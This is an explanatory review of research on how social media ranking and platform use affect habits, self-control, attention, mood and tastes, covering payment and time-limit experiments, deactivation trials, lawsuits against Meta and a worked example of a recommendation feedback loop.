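Researchers could test the supply effect by randomising creators instead of readers. A platform could reduce the reach of hostile posts by some randomly chosen creators and see whether those creators write fewer such posts over the next year. To find out whether readers' beliefs then change, the platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities, so that creators and their audiences were under the same rules, and compare them with others that kept the old ranking.

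## Effects on habits and self-control

Some of the experiments on political beliefs also showed that ranking affects how much people use a platform. Facebook and Instagram users who moved to a chronological feed spent much less time on those platforms, and people who turned on X's personalised feed were more likely to keep up their use. Extra time on an app earns the company money, but it can be good or bad for the user. People may stay longer because the feed is more interesting, or because they find it harder to stop.

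### Habit, self-control, enthusiasm and addiction

Suppose a woman with a bad back tries a 15-minute stretching video that YouTube recommends, and a month later she starts one every morning without thinking about it. She has formed a habit, because having watched the videos before makes her watch more now, and the habit benefits her. If asked on Sunday evening how she wanted to spend Monday morning, she would choose the video.

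A person who plans to watch one clip in bed but watches for an hour has a self-control problem, because they use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. They could have this problem without having a habit, if it happened only occasionally and watching one night didn't affect how much they watched the next.

Time spent on an app is not enough to identify overuse. A chess fan who watches three hours of tournament commentary a day, as planned, and is glad of it afterwards is not overusing the app, while someone who spends less time on it may be.

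The DSM-5, the main American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. People with the disorder struggle to control their gambling and continue despite harmful consequences. The manual has no diagnosis of social media addiction.

Economists use the word "addiction" more broadly. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines digital addiction as the combination of habit formation and self-control problems. The two reinforce each other, because spending an unplanned hour on an app tonight makes someone want to use it more tomorrow.

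### Paying people to use their phones less

To measure both parts of this definition, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in the spring of 2020, and 1,933 stayed to the end. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the study covered, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

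The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps, up to $150 over three weeks. They announced the offer three weeks before it began and kept recording app use for six weeks after it ended.

| Period | Difference from the comparison group, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments, after the announcement | −5 |
| Three weeks with payments | −56 (39%) |
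| First three weeks after payments ended | −19 |
| Fourth to sixth weeks after payments ended | −12 (8%) |

Participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped. This is the evidence for habit formation, since use would have returned to normal if the money had been the only influence. But the researchers note that other processes could produce the same pattern. For instance, friendships on an app may weaken when someone neglects them, which would make the app less rewarding to return to. The recommendation system would also have had less recent behaviour to learn from, so the feed may have become less appealing.

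Participants knew that using the apps was habit-forming but mostly ignored this when deciding whether to open one. They understood that the payments would have a lasting effect, and their predictions of their own later use were close to what happened. Yet they hardly cut back before the payments started, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn. According to the researchers' model, people who fully considered their habits would have cut use by about 16 minutes a day during this waiting period. Participants cut it by about two minutes a day in the second half of the period.

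### Letting people limit themselves

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, so setting a higher one in a moment of temptation had no immediate effect. When an app's time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed it. Some participants could extend the limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

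Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% of the group at some point set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. People who were happy with how they expected to behave would have had little reason to set such limits.

The researchers also measured how much people valued the tool. Participants chose repeatedly between keeping it for three weeks and taking a sum of money, and a small random group received what they had chosen. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool, though about 42% would give up nothing.

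The limits reduced total phone time by less than 22 minutes a day, because participants spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps.

Participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Those with neither payments nor limits used the six apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. Those with payments or limits reported slightly less compulsive phone use on questionnaires, and their general well-being changed little.

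### From a 16% cut to an estimate of 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the cut that the limits produced. The difference comes from their model of habit, which divides time into three-week periods:

s(t+1) = ρ × (s(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is a person's daily use in period t, and s(t) is their "habit stock", a running total of past use that fades over time. ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over from one period to the next. The researchers estimate it at 0.299. With ρ rounded to 0.3, someone who starts with no habit and uses an app for 100 minutes a day would have a stock of 30 in the next period, then 39, then about 42. The stock levels off at about 43, which is ρ / (1 − ρ) times daily use.

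A second equation gives use in each period. In simplified notation:

x(t) = λ × s(t) + (a − p + γ) / k

In this equation, a is the app's appeal to the person, and p is the price of an hour, normally zero. Temptation, γ (gamma), is the extra pull the person feels in the moment but would not count as a benefit when planning ahead. Both λ (lambda), the effect of habit on use, and k, people's sensitivity to price, come from the experiment.

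**Habit.** The payments cut use by 56 minutes, then by 19 minutes in the next period and 12 in the one after. In the model, ρ = 12/19 − 19/56, or about 0.29 with these rounded figures, and λ = 19 / (ρ × 56), or about 1.15 with the unrounded data.

Paying users $2.50 for each hour by which they reduce their use of the app works like a price, because each hour on the app costs them that much in lost income. The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, so the hourly payment needed to cut a full hour a day, k, would be about $2.68.

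The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so temptation is worth 2.68 × 24.3/60, or $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce use to what participants would have chosen in advance.

If temptation disappeared for good, use would fall by 24.3 minutes immediately, then fall further as the habit stock shrank. In the long run, each minute of lasting reduction would lower the stock by 0.43, which would cut use by another 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 minutes. If D is the total reduction, then D = 24.3 + 0.49D, so D is about 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153.

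About half of the estimate therefore comes directly from the experiment, and the other half depends on habits amplifying the change. If the equations are right, habits should have increased the effect of the limits from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33 in the next three and about 41 by the last three. Instead, the effect shrank a little, to 19 minutes in the final week.

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either could be true, but the amplification did not appear in the group whose behaviour the model was meant to explain, so the 16% cut is better supported than the 31%.

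The 31% figure may also be too low. Many participants could extend their limits, so the limits probably removed only part of the temptation. The researchers' other methods put temptation at about $1 to $3 an hour, and the estimate rises when they weight the sample to resemble the American population.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a brief for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

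### The cost of overuse and the value of the apps

An unplanned hour on an app still gives the user some enjoyment, so the loss is smaller than the value of the whole hour. In the model, the net loss from overuse ranges from almost nothing for the most valuable minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the least valuable, averaging about 55 cents an hour. At 24.3 minutes of overuse a day, that is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limits, which makes the estimate more believable.

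Across 254 million American users, the loss totals about $20.3 billion a year. In the same brief, Allcott and colleagues report estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. These figures are compatible because people can use a platform more than they want to and still benefit from it overall.

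The comparison is rough, though, because the $20.3 billion covers only the immediate 24 minutes, not the 48 in the long-run estimate, and leaves out any slow effect of heavy use on a person's life. After a year of using their phones less, people might feel calmer or miss the contact with friends, and a three-month experiment can't show which.

The surplus estimate may also be too high, because researchers usually base it on how much a person would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays. Suppose a student's classmates make their plans on Instagram. She might want $50 to leave for a month, mainly because she would miss the invitations, and still prefer that nobody in her year used it. Her $50 would count as a benefit of Instagram, although much of it would compensate her for being the only one to leave.

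Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a 2025 paper. Users reported that they benefited from social media when they considered only their own use, but the overall effect on welfare was negative once the researchers included the harm to people who don't use the platforms.

The student may have excellent self-control, so a time limit would not help her. She needs her classmates to leave with her. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, tries to solve the same problem for parents by having them pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at around age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least 10 families from the same grade and school have signed.

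Overuse and social pressure can also reinforce each other. If one person posts and replies more than they meant to, their friends have more reason to open the app, and the friends' habits grow stronger too. The model does not include this effect.

### How much of the effect comes from ranking

Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what people saw in it, so the experiment measured the combined effect of everything in the apps, including ranked posts, notifications, endless scrolling and messages from friends. It also counted time in web browsers, which people might have spent on unrelated things such as reading recipes. The 31% estimate therefore doesn't measure the share of use that recommendation algorithms cause.

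The feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X come closer to isolating the algorithm's effect, because participants kept their friends and notifications. They are reasonable evidence that personalised ranking increases use, although switching the algorithm off on X had no clear effect on use. They don't show whether the extra use is a self-control problem.

Researchers could find out by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could give one group a personalised feed and another a chronological one for two months, and let everyone set time limits. If ranking creates temptation, the personalised group should set limits that cut their use by more. If ranking only makes the feed more interesting, they should be content to let themselves watch more. Afterwards the researchers could put everyone on the same feed. If the first group still used the app more, that would be evidence of habit.

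In their brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish between features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future and features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds raise watch time, so a company that looks only at engagement can't tell them apart.

Short videos have also become much more popular since the experiment, and TikTok was not among the six apps. The study took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before, although their answers about wanting to cut down were similar to answers about 2019. The surveys guided people through setting limits, and a tool they had to find in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. All participants were adults, with an average age of 34. The main effects were similar among those under 30, but the study can't show how large they are for teenagers.

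### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Critics object that "addiction" suggests an illness, which the researchers did not diagnose in these experiments. Researchers in different fields still disagree about how to define social media addiction. The economic definition has no minimum level of harm, so it covers someone with a mild habit who regularly watches for ten minutes longer than intended. A psychiatrist would also ask whether the person kept watching despite losing sleep, work or friends.

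Survey estimates of addiction depend heavily on where researchers draw the line. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one thing the researchers classed as a component of moderate addiction. One component was checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70% did. Many people do that to turn off an alarm or read a message, and a behavior this common is of little use for identifying those who need help. A smaller share, 41%, reported at least one component of severe addiction, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down.

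Allcott and colleagues reply that the economic definition is precise and measurable. Economists have applied it to smoking and alcohol, and its two parts resemble the features of gambling disorder. It also lets researchers estimate overuse without classifying people as sick or healthy, which suits a problem that varies so much from person to person.

This is a good defence of the measurements, but it doesn't justify treating the 31% as a rate of illness, because that figure is a share of minutes rather than of people. Finding out how many users have a disorder would require clinical interviews. "Overuse" would be a less confusing term for the finding, although it leaves out the role of habit.

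### Court cases and regulation

The plaintiff in K.G.M. v. Meta, a jury trial in Los Angeles, was a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. According to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jurors considered whether Meta and YouTube should have known that their platforms endangered children, whether the companies designed the platforms negligently, and whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in her illness.

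In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

On 9 June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July. YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

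The verdict is weak evidence about recommendation algorithms in general, because the jury heard one woman's case and judged the platforms' design as a whole. A court can hold a company responsible without determining how much of a user's time on the platform was due to ranking and how much to notifications.

A second trial in Los Angeles, due to start on 27 July, never took place. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plaintiff, a 15-year-old boy from Florida, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap and then dropped his claim against Meta without payment. His lawyers said he was worried about enduring a trial lasting weeks.

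American states had more success. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children, according to the ABA Journal. In August a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. They accused it of making its apps addictive to children and hiding the risks, which Meta denied. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Meta settled in the second week for $17 billion, to be paid over ten years. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

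Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also offer them a feed without personalised ranking. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes*, Meta will also show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed.

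The 2020 experiment gives only limited guidance on how well this will work, because its participants were adults who chose their own limits, and these teenagers will not choose theirs. The teenagers may also switch to other apps, where the adults spent about half of the time they saved. The settlement partly accounts for this. According to Livermore Vine, the daily limit falls to one hour if other social media platforms agree to limits too. Parents and school districts were still pursuing claims against Meta in late August, and Google, Snap and TikTok faced similar suits.

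New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 targets recommendation systems more directly. It bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent. If platforms comply, researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in neighbouring states to see how much of their use depends on ranking.

In 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the European Union's Digital Services Act. The finding is not a final decision, and TikTok can contest it. Because the Act deals with the risks a service creates, the Commission, unlike Kaley's lawyers, can act without proving that a service made a particular person ill.

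## Effects on attention, mood and well-being

Unplanned time on an app could lower people's mood or make it harder for them to concentrate after they put the phone down. Researchers have run experiments on both possibilities, but most change a person's access to an app or to the whole internet, and few change only the recommendations.

### What "attention" means and how researchers test it

In this research, the word "attention" covers four related abilities.

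| Ability | Everyday example | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | Staying alert on a long motorway drive | Responding to a steady stream of pictures for several minutes |
| Inhibitory control | Leaving the phone alone when it buzzes | Pressing a key for most pictures but holding back for a rare kind |
| Working memory | Keeping a phone number in mind while looking for a pen | Repeating a list of digits backwards |
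| Prospective memory (remembering intentions) | Remembering to buy milk on the way home | Pressing a special key when a certain word appears during another task |

The gradual-onset continuous performance task, or gradCPT, tests sustained attention and inhibitory control together. For five minutes, photographs fade into one another on a screen. Nine out of ten show cities, and the person should press the space bar for those and do nothing when a mountain appears. Missed cities suggest that the person's mind has wandered, while presses for mountains suggest that they couldn't hold back. The score, d-prime, combines both kinds of error:

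d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who presses for 98% of cities and 24% of mountains scores 2.05 + 0.71, or about 2.76. Someone who presses for the same percentage of each scores zero.

### Correlations between short video and concentration

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 71 studies of short-form video, such as TikTok clips and Instagram Reels, with 98,299 participants. People who engaged more with short video had poorer attention (r = −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control (r = −0.41). The correlation with mental health was weaker overall (r = −0.21) and was strongest for stress (−0.34) and anxiety (−0.33). The meta-analysis found no link between short video use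 and body image or self-esteem.

A correlation of −0.38 means that someone whose engagement is one standard deviation above average typically scores 0.38 standard deviations below average on attention. Engagement statistically accounts for about 14% of the variance in attention (0.38 squared).

The results on cognition come from only 14 of the 71 studies, all of them Chinese, as the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*. The correlations also depend heavily on what counts as engagement.

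| Measure of short-video use | Correlation with cognition | Correlation with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −0.20 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Addiction (habitual, uncontrolled use) | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Intensity (emotional attachment to the apps) | −0.55 | −0.14 |

Brown reasonably argues that time spent should matter more if watching the videos wore down people's attention. But *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) calls people's reports of their own screen time "notoriously unreliable", and random errors in a measure weaken its correlation with everything else. Addiction questionnaires have the opposite problem because they ask whether people struggle to stop watching, so they partly measure self-control.

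These correlations don't show what causes what. Constant swiping might make it harder to concentrate, but someone who already finds it hard to read for ten minutes may prefer 20-second videos. A person who sleeps badly may also watch more at night and concentrate less the next day, even if the videos don't affect their concentration. Many of the studies measured people only once, and esanum's *TikTok and Co* reports that Nguyen and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from them.

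### Laboratory experiments on memory for intentions

*Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether short video affects prospective memory. The 60 participants looked at strings of letters and pressed one key for a real German word and another for a made-up one. If the word was "blau", "lila" or "grün" (blue, purple or green), they had to remember to press a special key instead. Each session had 160 ordinary strings and 16 colour words. Between two sessions, participants spent a ten-minute break resting, scrolling through their own Twitter feed, watching a single YouTube video or watching their own TikTok feed.

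In the TikTok group, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49%, or from about 13 of the 16 words to eight. Accuracy did not drop significantly in the other groups, and the TikTok group did no worse on the ordinary strings. After the break, the TikTok participants still remembered the colour words about half the time. Chiossi and colleagues describe this performance as close to guessing, but someone who had forgotten the colour words entirely would have pressed the ordinary key and scored zero.

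Each group had around 15 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers also assigned each person either to rest or to the app they used most, so everyone in the TikTok group was a regular TikTok user, and regular users may differ from other people. Participants took the test straight after the break, so it could not detect a lasting decline.

The Twitter feed changed subject quickly but contained little video, and the YouTube group watched one video on one subject. Since neither had an effect, Chiossi and colleagues suspect that the combination of video and rapid switching causes the problem. Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, varied the pace of switching in a similar test with 45 people. Those who could switch between short videos without limit got worse at remembering what they intended to do, while those with limited switching got better.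 Short videos probably don't improve anyone's memory, so practice or chance may explain the improvement. In groups this small, chance may also have exaggerated the decline.

### Blocking mobile internet for two weeks

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, studied a longer period. They asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. A random half started the block at once, and the others started two weeks later.

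| Outcome | Blocked at once: before → after two weeks | Still waiting: before → after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use, minutes a day | 314 → 161 | 336 → 322 |
| Well-being index, 1 to 7 | 4.65 → 5.05 | 4.45 → 4.54 |
| Mental health index, 1 to 7 | 4.58 → 5.22 | 4.45 → 4.49 |
| Sustained attention, d′ | 2.75 → 2.91 | 2.85 → 2.81 |

The second group improved by similar amounts once its mobile internet was blocked. Two weeks after the first group got mobile internet back, its well-being and mental health were still better than at the start, and its phone use was 49 minutes a day lower.

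Castelo and colleagues compare the gain in attention to reversing about ten years of age-related decline. For someone who pressed for 98% of cities both times, a rise in score from 2.75 to 2.91 would mean wrongly pressing for about 20% of mountains instead of 24%. Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, because the waiting group took the same test twice without improving.

Expectations may explain some of the gains in mood. Participants knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83% were motivated to use their phones less. The waiting group reported significantly fewer lapses of attention after two weeks without blocking anything, although their test scores hadn't changed. Questionnaire scores in this trial could evidently improve without any change in the ability they were supposed to measure.

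The abstract also reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, which sounds more impressive than it is. In the waiting group, 47% improved on well-being, 52% on mental health and 46% on attention over the first two weeks. If these changes were independent of one another, about 86% of people would improve on at least one with no treatment. (The true figure is probably lower, because people who feel happier also tend to report better mental health.)

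Only 119 people, a quarter of those who had agreed to the block, kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis includes people who didn't comply, but leaves out the third of participants who missed at least one survey. Those who completed all three surveys had started with better mental health and attention than those who didn't, so the results may not apply to people who are doing worse on either.

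### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Deactivation experiments are more specific, because participants give up one platform and keep their phones. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. Among the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate their accounts.

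Leaving freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% of the group agreed that leaving had been good for them. However, the group's knowledge of the news was 0.19 standard deviations lower.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger deactivation experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of each sample to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks. Both groups deactivated, which made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected.

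An index of how happy, depressed and anxious people had felt improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook experiment and 0.041 in the Instagram experiment. The Instagram result is less certain because it is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes the researchers had planned to test.

These gains are small. Leaving Facebook would move someone in the middle of the index past 2.4% of other people. The average effect on the separate questions is the same size as 3.8% of people changing their answer about how often they felt happy from "sometimes" to "often". For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations.

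Measured on the same scale, the gain from blocking mobile internet is about three times the gain from leaving Facebook, rather than the five times that Castelo and colleagues suggest. They divided their effects by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, whereas the Facebook figure uses the standard deviation of scores across people. The means and standard errors in their paper imply a gain of about 0.27 standard deviations across people, after subtracting the waiting group's small improvement, compared with 0.09 for leaving Facebook. The two trials also used different questions and attracted different volunteers.

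Participants who left a platform in 2020 mostly switched to other apps. Leaving Facebook cut total app use by only nine minutes a day, and leaving Instagram had no clear effect on it. Less time on the phone therefore can't easily explain why the Instagram group felt slightly better. Instagram may make people feel slightly worse than the apps they use instead.

### Who gains most

Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three Instagram groups were less than half as large and not clearly different from zero. People over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger adults. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

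The 2018 experiment found greater gains among people who felt worst at the start, but the larger 2020 experiment found no significant difference. In the trial of blocked phones, people who were more afraid of missing out gained more. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) describes newer research on young adults who used social media heavily and already had internalizing problems, such as anxiety or low mood. Their symptoms improved when they used it less, but people who recover may also spend less time online, which would produce the same association.

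### Experiments with partial limits

Few people want to give up their phones or accounts altogether, so several researchers have tested smaller cuts. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) describes an earlier review, which found that cutting or stopping social media use reduced depression in five of seven randomised trials. In a German trial, asking people to use their smartphones for an hour less each day for a week produced stronger and more stable benefits after four months than asking them to abstain for that week.

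The newest randomised evidence is less encouraging. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments in which researchers told more than 870 young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The participants' mental health did not improve, and the vast majority went over the limit.

The result shows that telling people to use social media less probably won't help them much. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if they did use it less. The experiments were also too small to detect effects as small as those in the deactivation studies. If the researchers had pooled 870 people and split them into two equal groups, without statistical adjustments, the margin of error would have been about 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.09 gain from leaving Facebook.

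Studies without a randomised comparison group report much bigger benefits. Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, followed 373 young adults and report that a one-week break from social media reduced symptoms of depression by 24.8% and anxiety by 16.1%. But people who take a break because they feel bad will often feel better a week later anyway. Participants' total screen time rose slightly during the break.

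### The dispute over adolescents

These experiments tested adults, but most of the public argument is about children and teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the best-known advocate of the view that social media have damaged young people's mental health. Supporters of this view point out that depression and suicide rose sharply while smartphones and social media were spreading.

Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. In an experiment, leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large on people of that age. Allcott and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show how much of the trend Instagram caused, since five weeks without an account is very different from growing up in a school where everyone has one.

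Critics reply that teenagers who use social media more are barely more distressed than other teenagers. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) finds only a weak link between time spent and distress. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) uses two large studies to argue against Haidt's account. *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), goes further, saying that time on social media predicts "basically zero" of youth mental health once researchers control for neuroticism, family and school.

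But controlling for neuroticism could hide some of the harm. If social media made a girl more anxious, she would probably also score higher on neuroticism, and comparing her only with equally neurotic girls would remove part of the effect. A weak correlation also doesn't prove that the effect is weak. In the 2018 experiment, correlations greatly overstated the effect of Facebook, and in the 2020 experiments they were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is equally a problem for Haidt's supporters and his critics.

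Some evidence comes closer to showing cause. One study used the spread of Facebook through American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. The students were young adults rather than children, and Facebook had no news feed at the time. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues also cite studies in which restricting phones at school improved pupils' well-being, academic performance or both. These restrictions affect games and messages as well as social media.

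*Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes new research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start using social media may matter as much as restrictions on platforms.

Haidt's claim is about a change in the social life of a generation, but most trials assign individuals, whose friends stay online, and few have included anyone under 18. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health* describes a new trial that instead assigns whole peer groups of young people to cut their screen use, which will make it a better test of his claim.

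### Ranking, format or time on the phone

Evidence that the ranking algorithm itself affects mood is weak. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed the order of posts for months and found no significant effect on well-being, but the change covered only a few minutes of use a day, on computers. The harm to students before Facebook had a feed must have had another cause, such as comparing themselves with classmates. No experiment here compared the same short-video app with and without personalised recommendations, so the effect of TikTok's algorithm on attention is unknown.

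The laboratory experiments suggest that the format matters more than the algorithm. Twitter users in the study by Chiossi and colleagues also scrolled through their own feeds, but they became no worse at remembering what they intended to do, and Barton and Smyth found that the pace of switching mattered. An algorithm could still contribute indirectly by supplying clips good enough to keep someone swiping for an hour. To separate the two effects, researchers could show personalised clips to one group and random clips to another, and let half of each group swipe freely while the rest watch every clip to the end.

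Outside the laboratory, the best evidence for an effect on attention concerns time spent on the phone. Blocking mobile internet improved scores on an objective test of attention, and people paid to use social media less in the time-limit experiment also reported less distraction. But the block removed news, games, shopping and email as well as every feed. During the block, participants spent more time with other people, exercised more and slept a little longer. Statistically, these changes helped to explain their better mood, but none of them explained the improvement in attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that attention may have improved because people had more practice at doing one thing at a time.

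## Effects on tastes and interests

A streaming service or shop can easily see from its logs that a person is watching or buying different things than a year ago. It is harder to tell whether the person's tastes have changed, because several processes produce the same logs.

### Learning, revealing and creating a taste

Suppose Korean thrillers made up 5% of the films a man watched on a streaming service last year and make up 40% now. He may have loved them for a decade but watched them at the cinema, in which case the system has only learned a taste he already had. He may never have seen one until the service recommended one, and enjoyed it straight away, so the system revealed a taste he didn't know he had. Or he may have been lukewarm about the first few and grown to like the genre because the service kept showing it to him, in which case the system helped create the taste.

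In all three cases, the log shows more thrillers recommended and more thrillers watched. A survey before he joined would detect a taste he knew he had, and a trial viewing on his first day might detect one he didn't know about. To show that exposure created a taste, researchers would have to compare him with similar people who saw fewer thrillers, and later let everyone choose from the same list. Even then, it would be hard to distinguish revealing a taste from creating one, since many people need several tries before they enjoy opera or black coffee. Whether to call that self-discovery depends partly on values.

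Much of the apparent influence of recommendations comes from systems learning what people already like. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. They compared how likely someone is to watch a title the system has recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Of the difference, 51.3% came from the system choosing people who were already more inclined to watch. Another 41.9% came from recommendations having more effect on those people than on others, and only 6.8% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

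The researchers worked for Netflix and treated differences in what the system showed to otherwise similar users as random. They checked the model against a randomised experiment, and its predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated with the results at 0.86. But the model describes what people watch, so it can't show whether the 41.9% reflects existing but hidden tastes or new ones.

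An experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them, supports the idea that recommendations reveal tastes people already have. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 users for six months. They took the 750 films that the system rated highest for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group, only asked users what they expected of films from the second, and did neither with the third. Users watched about 3.0% of the films the site could recommend, 1.4% of those it only asked about, and 1.2% of the rest.

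Besides bringing a film to mind, a recommendation made users who were very unsure about the film less unsure and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. They were also more likely to look up the details. This is consistent with people using recommendations to find films they were already disposed to enjoy, but the experiment did not test whether the kinds of film they enjoyed changed.

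### The feedback loop, week by week

The concern that recommendation systems narrow people's tastes is based on a feedback loop. When a person slightly prefers one topic, the system shows more of it. The person then clicks on that topic more, partly because there is more of it to click on, and the system counts the extra clicks as evidence of a stronger preference.

A hypothetical music app offers a listener 100 songs a week, all jazz or folk. She plays 55% of the jazz songs it offers and 45% of the folk songs. In the first week, the app offers 55 jazz songs and 45 folk songs, so she plays about 30 jazz songs (0.55 × 55) and 20 folk songs (0.45 × 45). Because jazz makes up 60% of her plays, the app offers 60% jazz the next week.

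The table compares a version of this listener whose tastes are fixed with one whose tastes change. In the second version, the share of offered jazz songs that she plays moves a tenth of the way towards jazz's share of the feed each week, and her liking for folk falls by the same amount.

| Week | Fixed tastes: jazz in feed | Fixed tastes: jazz songs played | Drifting tastes: jazz in feed | Drifting tastes: jazz songs played |
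|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% | 75% | 58% |
| 7 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 61% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% | 97% | 69% |

With fixed tastes, the feed is 88% jazz by week ten, although she likes jazz no more than she did at the start. The app has made a counting error. If it divided her plays of each genre by the number of songs it offered in that genre, it would get 55% and 45% every week and leave the mix alone. That correction would also prevent the drift in the second version, because the feed would never move away from her tastes. However, even without this error, an app that always offered the genre with the higher rate would give her only jazz from the first week.

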